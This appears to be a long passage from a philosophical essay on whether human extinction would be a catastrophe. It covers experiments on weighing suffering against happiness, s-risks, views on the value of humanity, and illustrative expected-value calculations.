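In the first experiment, 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people. Some participants imagined that each person was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said 76 per cent of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone had a mixture of both feelings, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75 per cent of the time.

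Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In another experiment, the researchers therefore described mild feelings and told 278 people that the happiness and unhappiness were exactly equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average answers fell to 62 per cent of people and 60 per cent of the time, or about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which gives suffering no extra weight and is what a traditional utilitarian would say.

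These ratios are not exact weights. In a further experiment, 356 people saw a scale from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild feelings.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average percentage who must be happy | Percentage a traditional utilitarian would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72 | Just over 50 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65 | Just over 50 |
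| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82 | Just over 99 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62 | Just under 1 |

The researchers did not provide the last column, which is calculated from the numbers on the scale. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants asked for less happiness than a traditional utilitarian would. They evidently responded to the descriptions without multiplying the number of people by the strength of those people's feelings.

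The extra weight for suffering also disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral. In a world of one million neutral people, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. The two scores' distances from 4 did not differ significantly. A second study found the same symmetry with an empty world and with a world of ten billion. Most participants therefore seem to reject Benatar's premise that creating happy people is morally neutral.

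Suffering again counted for more than happiness when 789 people compared civilisations lasting millions of years. Their preference for a smaller unhappy civilisation was stronger than their preference for a larger happy one. They even preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, although the researchers had told them that resources and overpopulation would not be a problem. This fits poorly with Bostrom's calculations, in which every additional happy life adds as much value as the last.

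*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites the experiments as evidence that ordinary views favour preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. That is a reasonable reading of the comparison between civilisations. The abstract of *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* goes further, stating that applying the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report makes the world's total negative. That total depends on where zero is placed on the life satisfaction scale and on which of the experiments' several ratios is used.

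None of the average answers supports strict negative utilitarianism. A pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe does provide a little evidence for lexical intuitions. In it, 14 people considered whether to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their minds. But the sample was tiny, and someone can refuse to inflict pain without judging that the pain and pleasure together would make the world worse.

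### Risks of astronomical suffering

People who give suffering extra weight often worry less about extinction than about risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, in which suffering would occur on a scale far beyond anything in history. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* describes several ways such a catastrophe could also be an existential catastrophe. A permanent totalitarian regime might keep billions of people in slavery-like conditions in every generation. People might fill other planets with suffering wild animals, or create suffering digital minds, without realising that anything was wrong. An artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity and then run detailed simulations containing beings that suffer.

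However, a catastrophe of suffering need not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, each with a welfare of +10, but one in a hundred will instead have a welfare of −100. That makes 10¹⁴ terrible lives, over ten thousand times the number of people now alive. On the total view, this future still has 89 per cent of the value it could have had, so humanity has not lost most of its potential. On a view that gives the terrible lives ten times as much weight, the same future is worse than one with no lives in it.

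Bostrom's classifications include the worst futures but do not separate them from other existential catastrophes. A shriek can be "worse than worthless" or merely disappointing, and the 2013 grid has no separate level for "hellish" harms. Extinction and permanent torment are both existential catastrophes, so maxipok gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Greaves measures how much value an event destroys, so her approach can count torment as worse than extinction. But it raises a question about harm that is limited in time. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number after 2200, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value at least as much as extinction would. If the future after 2200 is worth 100 and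 the victims' lives are worth −150, the total is −50, which is worse than an empty world even on the total view.

Greaves suggests that a definition might exclude this case by requiring the loss to be permanent. In one sense the loss is permanent, since nothing after 2200 can undo the torture, so she considers whether the event reduces the value of the future as measured from every later date. From 2200 onwards the future is still worth 100, so the loss is not permanent in this sense. Her reason for excluding the case is practical, since a narrower definition keeps attention on the disasters that worry researchers, which would damage the whole future. She does not suggest that brief torture on this scale would be any less bad than extinction, but researchers who treated permanence as a test of importance would overlook it.

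How extinction ranks against other futures depends on the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, as well as on the facts. The following figures are invented, with happiness and suffering measured in the same units and extinction assumed to be painless.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value with equal weight | Value if suffering counts triple | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
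| Flourishing | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 850 | −50 |
| Troubled | 300 | 200 | 100 | −300 | −200 |
| Permanent tyranny | 50 | 400 | −350 | −1,150 | −400 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, only the tyranny is worse than extinction. If suffering counts three times as much, the troubled future is also worse than extinction, even though it contains more happiness than suffering. If only suffering counts, extinction is the best of the four outcomes. A lexical view gives the same result if every future in which humanity survives contains some suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

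Suppose a network of shelters would save a few thousand people from a war that would otherwise kill everyone, and their descendants would be equally likely to flourish or to fall under a permanent tyranny. The shelters have an expected value of 300 if happiness and suffering count equally, but −150 if suffering counts triple. Under maxipok, the shelters are worth building with either weighting, because they create a chance of an okay outcome where there was none.

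## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on happiness outweighing suffering

Many philosophers deny that the balance of future happiness and suffering determines whether extinction would be good or bad. Some think that people who never exist lose nothing, so their missing happiness cannot make extinction worse. Others think that extinction would destroy something besides welfare, such as a project that many generations share, or the point of much of what people do now. If the latter are right, extinction could be a catastrophe even if future happiness did not outweigh future suffering.

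In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) classifies views about extinction using the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. On equivalence views, only the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct are bad. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss, possibly a far greater one. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence is an improvement, though most people who hold them agree that the suffering and early deaths would be bad.

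Equivalence theorists, who include Torres "with some qualifications", would presumably not object if everyone freely chose not to have children. Sidgwick, an early further-loss theorist, called such a universal refusal "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

### If nothing further is lost

Jan Narveson held a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, on which we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people. As Torres explains, Narveson concluded that it would not be bad if everyone chose to be childless, and that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

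In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because someone who never exists cannot reject a principle, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person.

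The remaining harms are still terrible. Torres suggests that people who knew humanity was ending would suffer in ways that survivors of other disasters do not, because they could no longer console one another by saying it was not the end of the world. If everyone died instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists who agree with Epicurus about death might find nothing bad in it, while other equivalence theorists would still think it very bad.

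A pessimist can accept all of this, since none of it requires future lives to be good. But Narveson makes a claim about which outcomes are bad and derives his view of our duties from it, while Finneron-Burns asks which acts would be wrong. If an asteroid that nobody could have detected killed everyone, nobody would have acted wrongly, and her argument does not settle how bad the result would be.

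Narveson's view has trouble explaining how bad a catastrophe can be when people survive it. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over and lasts for a thousand years. The takeover affects who meets whom, so after a few generations none of the regime's subjects would have existed without it. If their lives are even barely worth living, the takeover was not worse for them, so on Narveson's view its only victims are people who were alive at the start or would have been born anyway. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Contractualists may be better able to explain what is wrong with the regime, because its later subjects can object to how their rulers treat them even if they owe their existence to it.

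Neutrality about creating happy people faces another difficulty, because most people who hold this view still think it bad to create miserable ones. Suppose a future contains 99 lives with a wellbeing of +10 and one with −10. If the happy lives add no value and the miserable one counts in full, this future is worth −10, and extinction is better. Being neutral about miserable lives too would avoid that result, but it would imply that creating a tortured person is not bad. A more promising answer is to let happy lives offset miserable ones without adding any value beyond that. This future would then be worth zero, so extinction would be neither better nor worse.

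### What the last generations would lose

James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) is neutral about when extinction happens, but explains why people dread it. Some generation has to be the last, and its projects will end prematurely. In a remark quoted in Handfield's *A good exit*, Lenman says that "from an impersonal standpoint" it makes no very obvious difference when this happens. But it matters to the last generation, whose position Lenman compares to that of people who planned to have children and then discovered that they could not.

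Handfield points out that this gives every generation a reason to postpone the end. If extinction comes in 2200 instead of 2100, the people alive in 2100 are better off because others will continue their work. The people alive in 2200 bear the misfortune of being last, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the delay is not worse for them. The same reasoning applies in 2200 and at every later date. A pessimist will object that each generation saves its own projects by creating another generation whose projects need saving in the same way. Handfield is also uneasy about the reasoning, because it leaves out any suffering in the lives that the delay creates. He thinks our descendants may one day have strong personal reasons to continue and an impartial duty to stop.

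Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives the best-known account of what the living would lose. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be dismayed, and that few would try to work out whether the destruction was good or bad on balance. It would end all love and creativity, but also all torture and oppression, and he thinks it is not immediately obvious which matters more. Scheffler infers that people do not care only about their own experiences, or only about getting the best total consequences. In his view, they value particular people, practices and institutions, and part of valuing something is wanting it to last.

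Some activities would also lose their point. A cure for cancer may take many decades to find, and most of its benefit would go to people not yet born. Researchers who knew about the asteroid would therefore have less reason to continue, and so would many people working on social reform or new buildings.

The asteroid would kill everyone's surviving friends and children, so it is hard to tell how much of the dismay is about later generations. Scheffler therefore uses a second case, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. In this case, everyone becomes infertile, but nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. Scheffler draws a more cautious conclusion. In a passage that Cholbi (2015) quotes, he says many things would come to matter less to us, because we would see less reason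 to do them, care less about them, and doubt their worth.

In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) had already argued that such claims are exaggerated. Most people's goals, such as graduating, marrying or travelling, fit within their own lifetimes. He doubts that mail carriers or hospital nurses want to leave a trace that lasts thousands of years. William Faulkner said that writers do want this, but Trisel thinks the goal is unrealistic and that failing to achieve it should distress us no more than being unable to jump to the moon.

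Trisel is right about many goals, but his list does not refute Scheffler, who conjectures that even activities that don't need successors might lose some of their appeal. Scheffler has little evidence for this, however, and admits that such guesses are impossible to verify. People already know that humanity will end some day, and few of them enjoy everyday activities any less. At most, then, the loss falls on generations close to the end. Handfield observes that if philosophy died out soon after his own death, this would damage his projects much more than Plato's.

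Part of Scheffler's argument holds even if future lives will be bad, because people alive now may still lose something when they learn that nobody will follow them. This makes extinction worse for them, but it doesn't show that the empty world afterwards is bad. The harm to them includes more than distress, since an asteroid that killed everyone without warning would still waste much of the work on cancer.

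The argument also applies to some of Bostrom's other categories. The contented society that never becomes posthuman, which is a kind of crunch, would satisfy Scheffler's requirement if its members carried on enough of what we value, so it would not be a catastrophe. It probably would be a catastrophe if humanity collapsed to permanent subsistence, or if it ended in a whimper in which our descendants lost all interest in friendship, science and music, even if they were perfectly happy without them.

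### Humanity as valuable in itself

Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has "final" value, meaning value for its own sake. Frick compares humanity with natural wonders, works of art and cultures, and thinks that the right response to such things is a disposition to sustain them.

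If a flood destroyed the cave paintings at Lascaux, most people would think something valuable had been lost, even if nobody would have visited the cave again. Similarly, if humanity has final value, a painless natural extinction would be a loss even though nobody caused it. Frick's argument is about our reasons for action, but unlike contractualism it can also explain why extinction would be a bad outcome. It does not imply that more people are always better, just as someone who loves a cathedral wants to preserve it but need not want a second one.

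But Frick says that his reason for preserving humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants' lives were not worth living. If Schopenhauer is right that no life is worth living, Frick's argument does not support humanity's survival. The argument is more effective against someone who thinks that suffering only slightly outweighs happiness, since humanity's own value could make up the difference.

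Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just survive. A permanent tyranny or a world of foragers struggling to stay alive would therefore frustrate much of what he wants, while a contented society on Earth might not. Whimpers are harder to assess, because it is unclear when our descendants would stop being part of humanity. Finneron-Burns (2024) notes in *'Humanity'* that many writers seem to include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it, and that they often treat humanity as a kind of corporate entity, separate from its members. A writer who included those reasons in the definition could describe any sufficiently bad future as the end of humanity, but only because of that definition.

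### Shared projects and debts to the dead

Robert Adams (1989) says in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that much of what we care about most in human lives cannot be found in a single experience or a short period. People treat their whole lives as projects, with a past they are responsible for and a future they can shape. Adams thinks this is presumably rational because it makes sense within our way of life, though he does not claim that any other way of living would be irrational.

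In a passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, Adams similarly sees humanity's future as a vast project that people generally share, including the search for knowledge, the development of the arts, and the hope for a more just society. This idea covers crunches better than the others do. If science and social progress stopped for ever, the project would have failed, even if billions of people lived comfortably. In Torres's example, copies of one religious extremist kill everyone and then flourish across the cosmos. Adams's idea can also explain what humanity would lose in that case, because the copies would not be continuing anything that the rest of us had begun.

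Loyalty to a project does not depend on adding up welfare, so pessimism about welfare does not by itself undermine it. But this loyalty gives a reason to preserve humanity only to people who think the project is worth pursuing. Hartmann also believed that humanity had a common task, but he thought the task was to end the world. Adams's argument can show that people who share his hopes would have reason to resist extinction and to mourn it, but not that an empty world would be worse from a point of view that everyone must accept.

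*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a related suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that it would be unfortunate if humanity went extinct soon because it would leave important business unfinished. Torres quotes one writer's list of such business: world peace, universal prosperity, the reign of law and the brotherhood of man. A pessimist could support much of this list, because peace and prosperity reduce suffering. However, such business can be finished, and if people achieved everything on the list by the year 3000, the list would give them no reason to object to a gentle extinction in 3001.

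Other philosophers appeal to duties to the past. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that if we let humanity die out, we wrong people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, since those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. The argument therefore fails if, as pessimists think, later lives will not be worth living. It is also unclear how many generations would be enough, since someone who died fighting a dictatorship in 1944 has already helped several.

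This argument is mainly about wrongdoing. If an unavoidable asteroid caused extinction, no one would have wronged past generations, although it might still be bad that their sacrifices achieved less than they had hoped. The argument applies to lasting tyranny at least as well as to extinction, because people who died for freedom would have more reason to feel betrayed by descendants who established a permanent dictatorship than by descendants who lived freely and chose to have no children.

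### Fanciullo's objection

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) criticises Scheffler's 2018 argument about the value of humanity itself, as well as the views of Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard. He calls these "additional value" views because on each, the value of humanity's survival depends partly on people's welfare and partly on something else. He finds them attractive at first sight, but argues that nobody can plausibly say how much the additional value is worth.

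Fanciullo starts with a future in which every life is miserable and cannot improve. Gradual extinction, in which the last generation lives out its days, is clearly better, and he expects defenders of additional value to agree. He thinks they would probably also prefer extinction if every life fell just short of being worth living. If every life were barely worth living, they would prefer survival. He then takes the future in which every life is barely worth living, makes the lives fall just short of that one at a time, and asks when survival stops being better than extinction.

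For someone who counts only welfare, this happens when good and bad lives balance exactly. Defenders of additional value have three options:

- They can say that survival stops being better as soon as total welfare is negative. The additional value then affects the verdict only when total welfare is exactly zero, so Fanciullo infers that it is worth no more than a slight change in one life.
- They can say that survival remains better for a while after that, but then they must say for how long. If each life is worth +1 or −1 and humanity's own value is 100, survival stops being better after 50 further changes, since each change lowers the total by 2. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 100 over any other number.
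- They can say that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal, as Einstein and Bach might be in genius. One more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater genius, so the two are not exactly equal. But this imprecision must also end somewhere before every life is bad, and again any particular point seems arbitrary.

Fanciullo concludes that we should prefer the view that only welfare counts. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than he suggests, because it applies whenever two different things matter. Nobody can say exactly how bad a headache must be to justify missing a friend's wedding, but that does not mean only the headache or only the wedding matters. People who count only welfare have the same problem when they decide how much joy would make up for an hour of torture. This problem is easy to miss in Fanciullo's example, because all the lives in it are close to neutral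 and each good one exactly cancels a bad one.

The inference in the first option is also doubtful. Humanity's additional value could be very large whenever total welfare is not negative, and disappear otherwise. Extinction in a neutral world would then be a serious loss, but making one person's life slightly worse could eliminate all of that value, which is hard to believe. The value more plausibly declines gradually as lives get worse. Fanciullo could still ask how quickly it declines, but a vague answer would not show that the value is trivial.

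His cases do highlight the defenders' shared concession that extinction would be better if future lives were bad enough. Frick might resist adding the two kinds of value together, but if they can be added, survival is better than extinction when W + H is greater than zero, where W is the total welfare of future people and H is humanity's additional value. Extinction can therefore be called a catastrophe even if future suffering outweighs happiness, but only if the excess of suffering is smaller than H.

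Over a long future, even a slightly negative average adds up to a very large negative total. Suppose humanity's own value equals that of eight billion excellent lives at +10 each, or 80 billion. Bostrom estimated 10¹⁶ lives for a future confined to the Earth. If these averaged only −0.001, their total would be −10 trillion, 125 times the size of humanity's own value. That value could keep pace if it grew in proportion to the number of lives, but this would be a strange way to value something that resembles a work of art. Unless the future is short or almost exactly neutral, the quality of the lives in it will usually determine whether extinction is the worse outcome.

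## Is the future likely to be better than no future?

For anyone who judges extinction by the balance of good and bad, whether it would be a catastrophe depends on what humanity's future would contain. At the end of the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the good would outweigh the bad. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit leaned towards thinking it would, because our descendants might make the future very good. But they might also make it very bad, and even a fairly small chance of that can determine whether extinction would be a catastrophe.

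### A calculation with three futures

Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and that humanity, if it survives, has one of three futures. The figures are invented.

| | Flourishing (worth 100) | Mediocre (worth 10) | Dystopia (worth −200) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 50% | 30% | 20% | 13 |
| Dystopia more likely | 40% | 30% | 30% | −17 |
| First estimate, with the dystopia counted double | 50% | 30% | 20% | −27 |

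On the first estimate, extinction would be a loss. It becomes the better outcome if ten percentage points of probability move from flourishing to dystopia, or if the probabilities stay the same but the dystopia counts double, as it might for someone who gives suffering extra weight. Without the extra weight, the expected value of the future falls to zero when the probability of dystopia reaches about 24 per cent, if the whole increase comes from flourishing. Nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent dystopia precisely enough to distinguish 20 per cent from 24.

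In every row, the chance of a flourishing or mediocre future is at least 70 per cent, so the future will probably be better than extinction. An optimist can therefore be right about what will probably happen but wrong about the expected value of survival.

The Sentience Institute notes that giving priority to preventing extinction assumes that survival has a highly positive expected value. On the first estimate, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival raises expected value by 0.13, while moving one point from dystopia to flourishing raises it by 3, about 23 times as much. Someone who accepted these figures would want to prevent extinction but would care far more about preventing dystopia.

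### Present human lives

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether the future will be good, and considers how people's lives go now. *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), a blog post about the book, describes one of the studies he uses. Three psychologists asked 8,500 people, at random times of day, what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if this had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40 per cent of their time.

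This method partly avoids Hartmann's objection that people forget unpleasant experiences, because they answer about the present moment. But the title of the post overstates the result, because people may skip a dull hour out of impatience, and the 40 per cent figure gives an hour in a queue the same weight as an hour of grief. When the researchers compared what people would skip with what they would keep, they found that about 12 per cent would in effect have skipped their whole lives.

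MacAskill also cites a survey in which 40 per cent of Americans said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16 per cent said more suffering, and 44 per cent said about equal amounts. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results. He concludes that perhaps a tenth of people have lives with negative wellbeing.

Most data on wellbeing come from surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Whether a rating of 4 means a good life or a bad one depends on the neutral point, where wellbeing is neither positive nor negative. MacAskill had only two small studies of this, which put it at about 0.6 in Ghana and Kenya and between 1 and 2 in Britain. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. If a billion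 people rate their lives at 5, their total wellbeing is 2.18 billion points a year using the average estimate, but −1.05 billion using the highest.

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. In a British pilot survey, people on average put the point at which life stops being worth living at 1.26, but the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. Dupret and Plant explain that the right question depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the natural neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale. If it is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to set the neutral point themselves. Setting the neutral point at 0 would imply that even a life of constant agony could not be bad, since nobody can report less than 0.

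Benatar claims that a life must be much better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing. Jamison and colleagues asked people in Brazil, China and Britain to compare policies that save people from dying and policies that save people from non-existence. The answers implied neutral points of 2.39 and 2.54. If many people made Benatar's distinction, we would expect a larger gap. However, the questions mixed several definitions of wellbeing, and Benatar could reply that most people have not thought about the difference between starting a life and continuing one.

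Even if nine people in ten have good lives, a minority of terrible lives could make total wellbeing negative. Surveys that only count the people below neutral cannot rule this out, because they do not measure how far below neutral those people are.

### Farmed and wild animals

Humans are a small minority of the creatures that may be able to suffer. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that for every human there were three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, ten thousand wild vertebrates, and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. They thought the average farmed animal's life was probably not worth living, since 93 per cent of farmed animals were on factory farms. They were less sure about wild animals, but noted that most small species produce huge numbers of young that soon die painfully.

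How much animal welfare affects the answer depends on how one compares, for example, an insect's welfare with a human's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space and takes animals with it. The expected value was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose one human has a welfare of +1, a thousand animals have −1 each, and each animal has a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the human. Weighted by neurons, the animals count for −0.1 and the total is +0.9. With square roots, each animal has a hundredth of the human's weight, so the animals count for −10 and the total is −9. Neither weighting has much theoretical support.

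Even if animal suffering makes the present balance negative, human extinction would not necessarily be an improvement, because most animals would outlive us. Human settlement has reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats. Suppose wild animals' lives have a total value of −1,000 with humans present and −1,100 without them, and human and farmed animal lives add up to −30. The world is then worth −1,030 with humans and −1,100 without. Someone who thinks wild animals have good lives would instead count the loss of habitat against human survival.

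All these figures are weak evidence about the distant future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that two hundred years of industrial history is a small basis for predicting what might be 500 million years on Earth and far longer elsewhere. They expect people will probably stop farming animals, or treat them better, as moral concern widens and meat substitutes become cheaper. But meat consumption per person had been rising for more than fifty years when they wrote. Someone in 1921 who predicted a century of moral progress would probably not have predicted factory farming.

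### What future people will want

One of MacAskill's arguments for optimism depends less on present conditions. People often produce good things on purpose, for themselves or for others, whereas most bad things are side effects of pursuing something else. Few people want suffering for its own sake, so as people become more powerful, they should get more of what they want, which is mostly good.

In a similar argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' preferences about the world with those we would have after long reflection. The two sets of preferences are parallel if future agents want what we would want, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would consider harmful, and orthogonal if they care about things to which we would be indifferent. Anti-parallel preferences should be rare because there are so many things to care about. Some future agents may create minds designed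 to be happy, and far fewer will create minds designed to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of human expansion into space is positive on most views that count welfare, though not on those that give strong priority to reducing suffering.

This argument is weakest on side effects. Suppose that future agents have 1,000 units of resources and spend 40 on creating happiness and 1 on creating suffering, and that each of these units produces 100 points of welfare or suffering. The balance is +3,900. They spend the other 959 units on orthogonal aims. If the side effects average −1 point per unit, the total is still +2,941, but if they average −5, it is −895. Factory farming is such a side effect, since farmers want cheap meat and don't want to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that nobody knows how well off the sentient "tools" of a future civilisation would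 be, such as digital minds that perform tasks or inhabit simulations. They hope that a little concern for these beings would greatly improve their welfare.

Evolution and competition also tend to spread values that encourage people to multiply and settle new places, whether or not the resulting lives are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that selection may favour patience over selfishness, because patient altruists will gather resources now to do good later. But a patient dictator can gather resources too, so they need another reason to expect patient people to be kind.

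Good futures may also be harder to achieve than bad ones. Many people think that a good life needs freedom, knowledge, love and achievement as well as pleasure, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka observed that a world of intense but mindless pleasure might be good but not very good, whereas a world of intense pain would be very bad. If an excellent future required five independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 33 per cent. People's good intentions would then be weaker evidence that the future will be excellent, though the other 67 per cent of futures need not be bad. This argument is weaker for a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure alone makes a life good.

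A more specific danger is that humans will spread wildlife beyond Earth. If there is even a one in a million chance that they will fill a million planets with wildlife like Earth's, or simulate as many animals, the expected additional wildlife equals all the wildlife on Earth. For someone who thinks that wild animals mostly suffer, the expected added suffering could outweigh any reduction in suffering that humans achieve on Earth.

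### What would happen without us

The comparison so far has assigned extinction a value of 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, however, that if humans died out, another species on Earth, aliens or an artificial intelligence might settle the same part of space, and that their values would probably be further from ours. This matters most to pessimists, who may have to compare a bad human future with a worse alternative. If human expansion would be bad, human survival is still the better prospect when p × x is greater than 1, where p is the probability that other settlers arrive and x is how many times as bad as ours their expansion would be. With a one in four chance of other settlers, their expansion would have to be more than four times as bad as ours. There is little evidence either way, since ours is the only technological species we know of. Any successors would also start later, perhaps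 by millions of years, and so reach less of the universe.

Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that this possible benefit was larger than the suffering human expansion would cause, but their estimate relies on a guess that future agents would devote 40 times as much to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. If the ratio is instead 10 to 1, which is also a guess, and everything else in the estimate stays the same, the suffering caused is larger than the benefit.

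Their remaining arguments concern the side effects of trying to prevent extinction. Such efforts also make lesser catastrophes less likely and often encourage peace and cooperation between countries. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. These are good reasons to support these efforts, even for some pessimists, but they don't show that survival is better than extinction.

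Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for a positive result is plausible for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and expects future agents to care about the beings they create. But the result becomes negative with modest changes to assumptions that nobody can currently check, so their description of it as "robustly positive" from many perspectives is too strong.

### Survival and the quality of the future

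In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi separate two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, it changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

They call (P₁ − P₀)K₀ the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call P₁(K₁ − K₀) its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok counts only the existential impact. Their strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without catastrophe would otherwise be worth 100, the government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5.

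The formula works only if every existential catastrophe has the same value, which it sets at zero. That value fits painless extinction but not a dystopia worth −200. An action that turned a 10 per cent chance of extinction into a 10 per cent chance of that dystopia would leave P and K unchanged but lower expected value by 20. People who doubt the survival assumption often worry about this sort of change, and a full account would need a third term for it.

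### Bostrom's two clusters

Maxipok would be good advice if trajectory impact were always negligible, and Bostrom suggested a reason why it might be. In a remark that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. He thought extinction was close to all-or-nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

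MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this claim Dichotomy: nearly all possible futures have either a value close to zero or a high positive value, whatever anyone does. This version leaves out the dystopia. If the bad cluster lies near zero and the good one has a substantial probability, survival must have a positive expected value, so Dichotomy already contains the survival assumption. Bostrom's phrase "very bad ones" allows for futures worse than extinction, and if those are included, the average value across the two clusters could be negative.

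MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy for other reasons. They doubt that every decent civilisation will converge on the best future, since an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. They are undecided about whether the best use of resources is vastly better than any other likely use, which would make almost every imperfect future nearly worthless by comparison. Even if it is, different groups might control different parts of space. If the groups that use their resources well controlled 30 per cent of all resources, the future could have about 30 per cent of its possible value, which would put it in neither cluster.

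MacAskill and Assadi reject another possible defence of maxipok, that only catastrophes have lasting effects. They argue that people could make particular values or institutions permanent this century, for example by using advanced artificial intelligence to enforce a constitution or by dividing up territory in space for the first time. They think this is at least as likely as extinction.

### If goodness has a limit and badness does not

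Another possible reason for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace, with little animal suffering. Many people would feel that this was close to the best possible future, and would not give it up for a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of something even better and a 999 in 1,000 chance of painless extinction. If value has a limit near this point, many futures would come close to that limit.

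A limit on badness is much harder to believe in than a limit on goodness. Suppose that a hell of excruciating suffering will fill the solar system unless people use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as much torment is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 0.1, which would be right for the chance of the larger hell.) Making a utopia ten times larger does not seem to make it nearly ten times as good.

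If badness can grow without limit but goodness cannot, preventing extinction can be harmful. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. Suppose a utopia is worth 1 and a hell that used all these systems is worth −10²². Even if the hell has a probability of only one in 10²⁰, it contributes −100 to the expected value of survival, while the utopia contributes at most 1. Survival would then be worse in expectation than extinction, even though the utopia was almost certain.

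MacAskill and Assadi use this result to argue that an upper limit does not support maxipok, and they do not recommend extinction. The result also removes one reason for having an upper limit, which is to stop a tiny chance of an enormous good from dominating every decision. Without a lower limit, a tiny chance of an enormous evil dominates instead. Someone who finds that unreasonable could set a lower limit too, but would then have to accept that beyond a certain point, more torment makes an outcome almost no worse.

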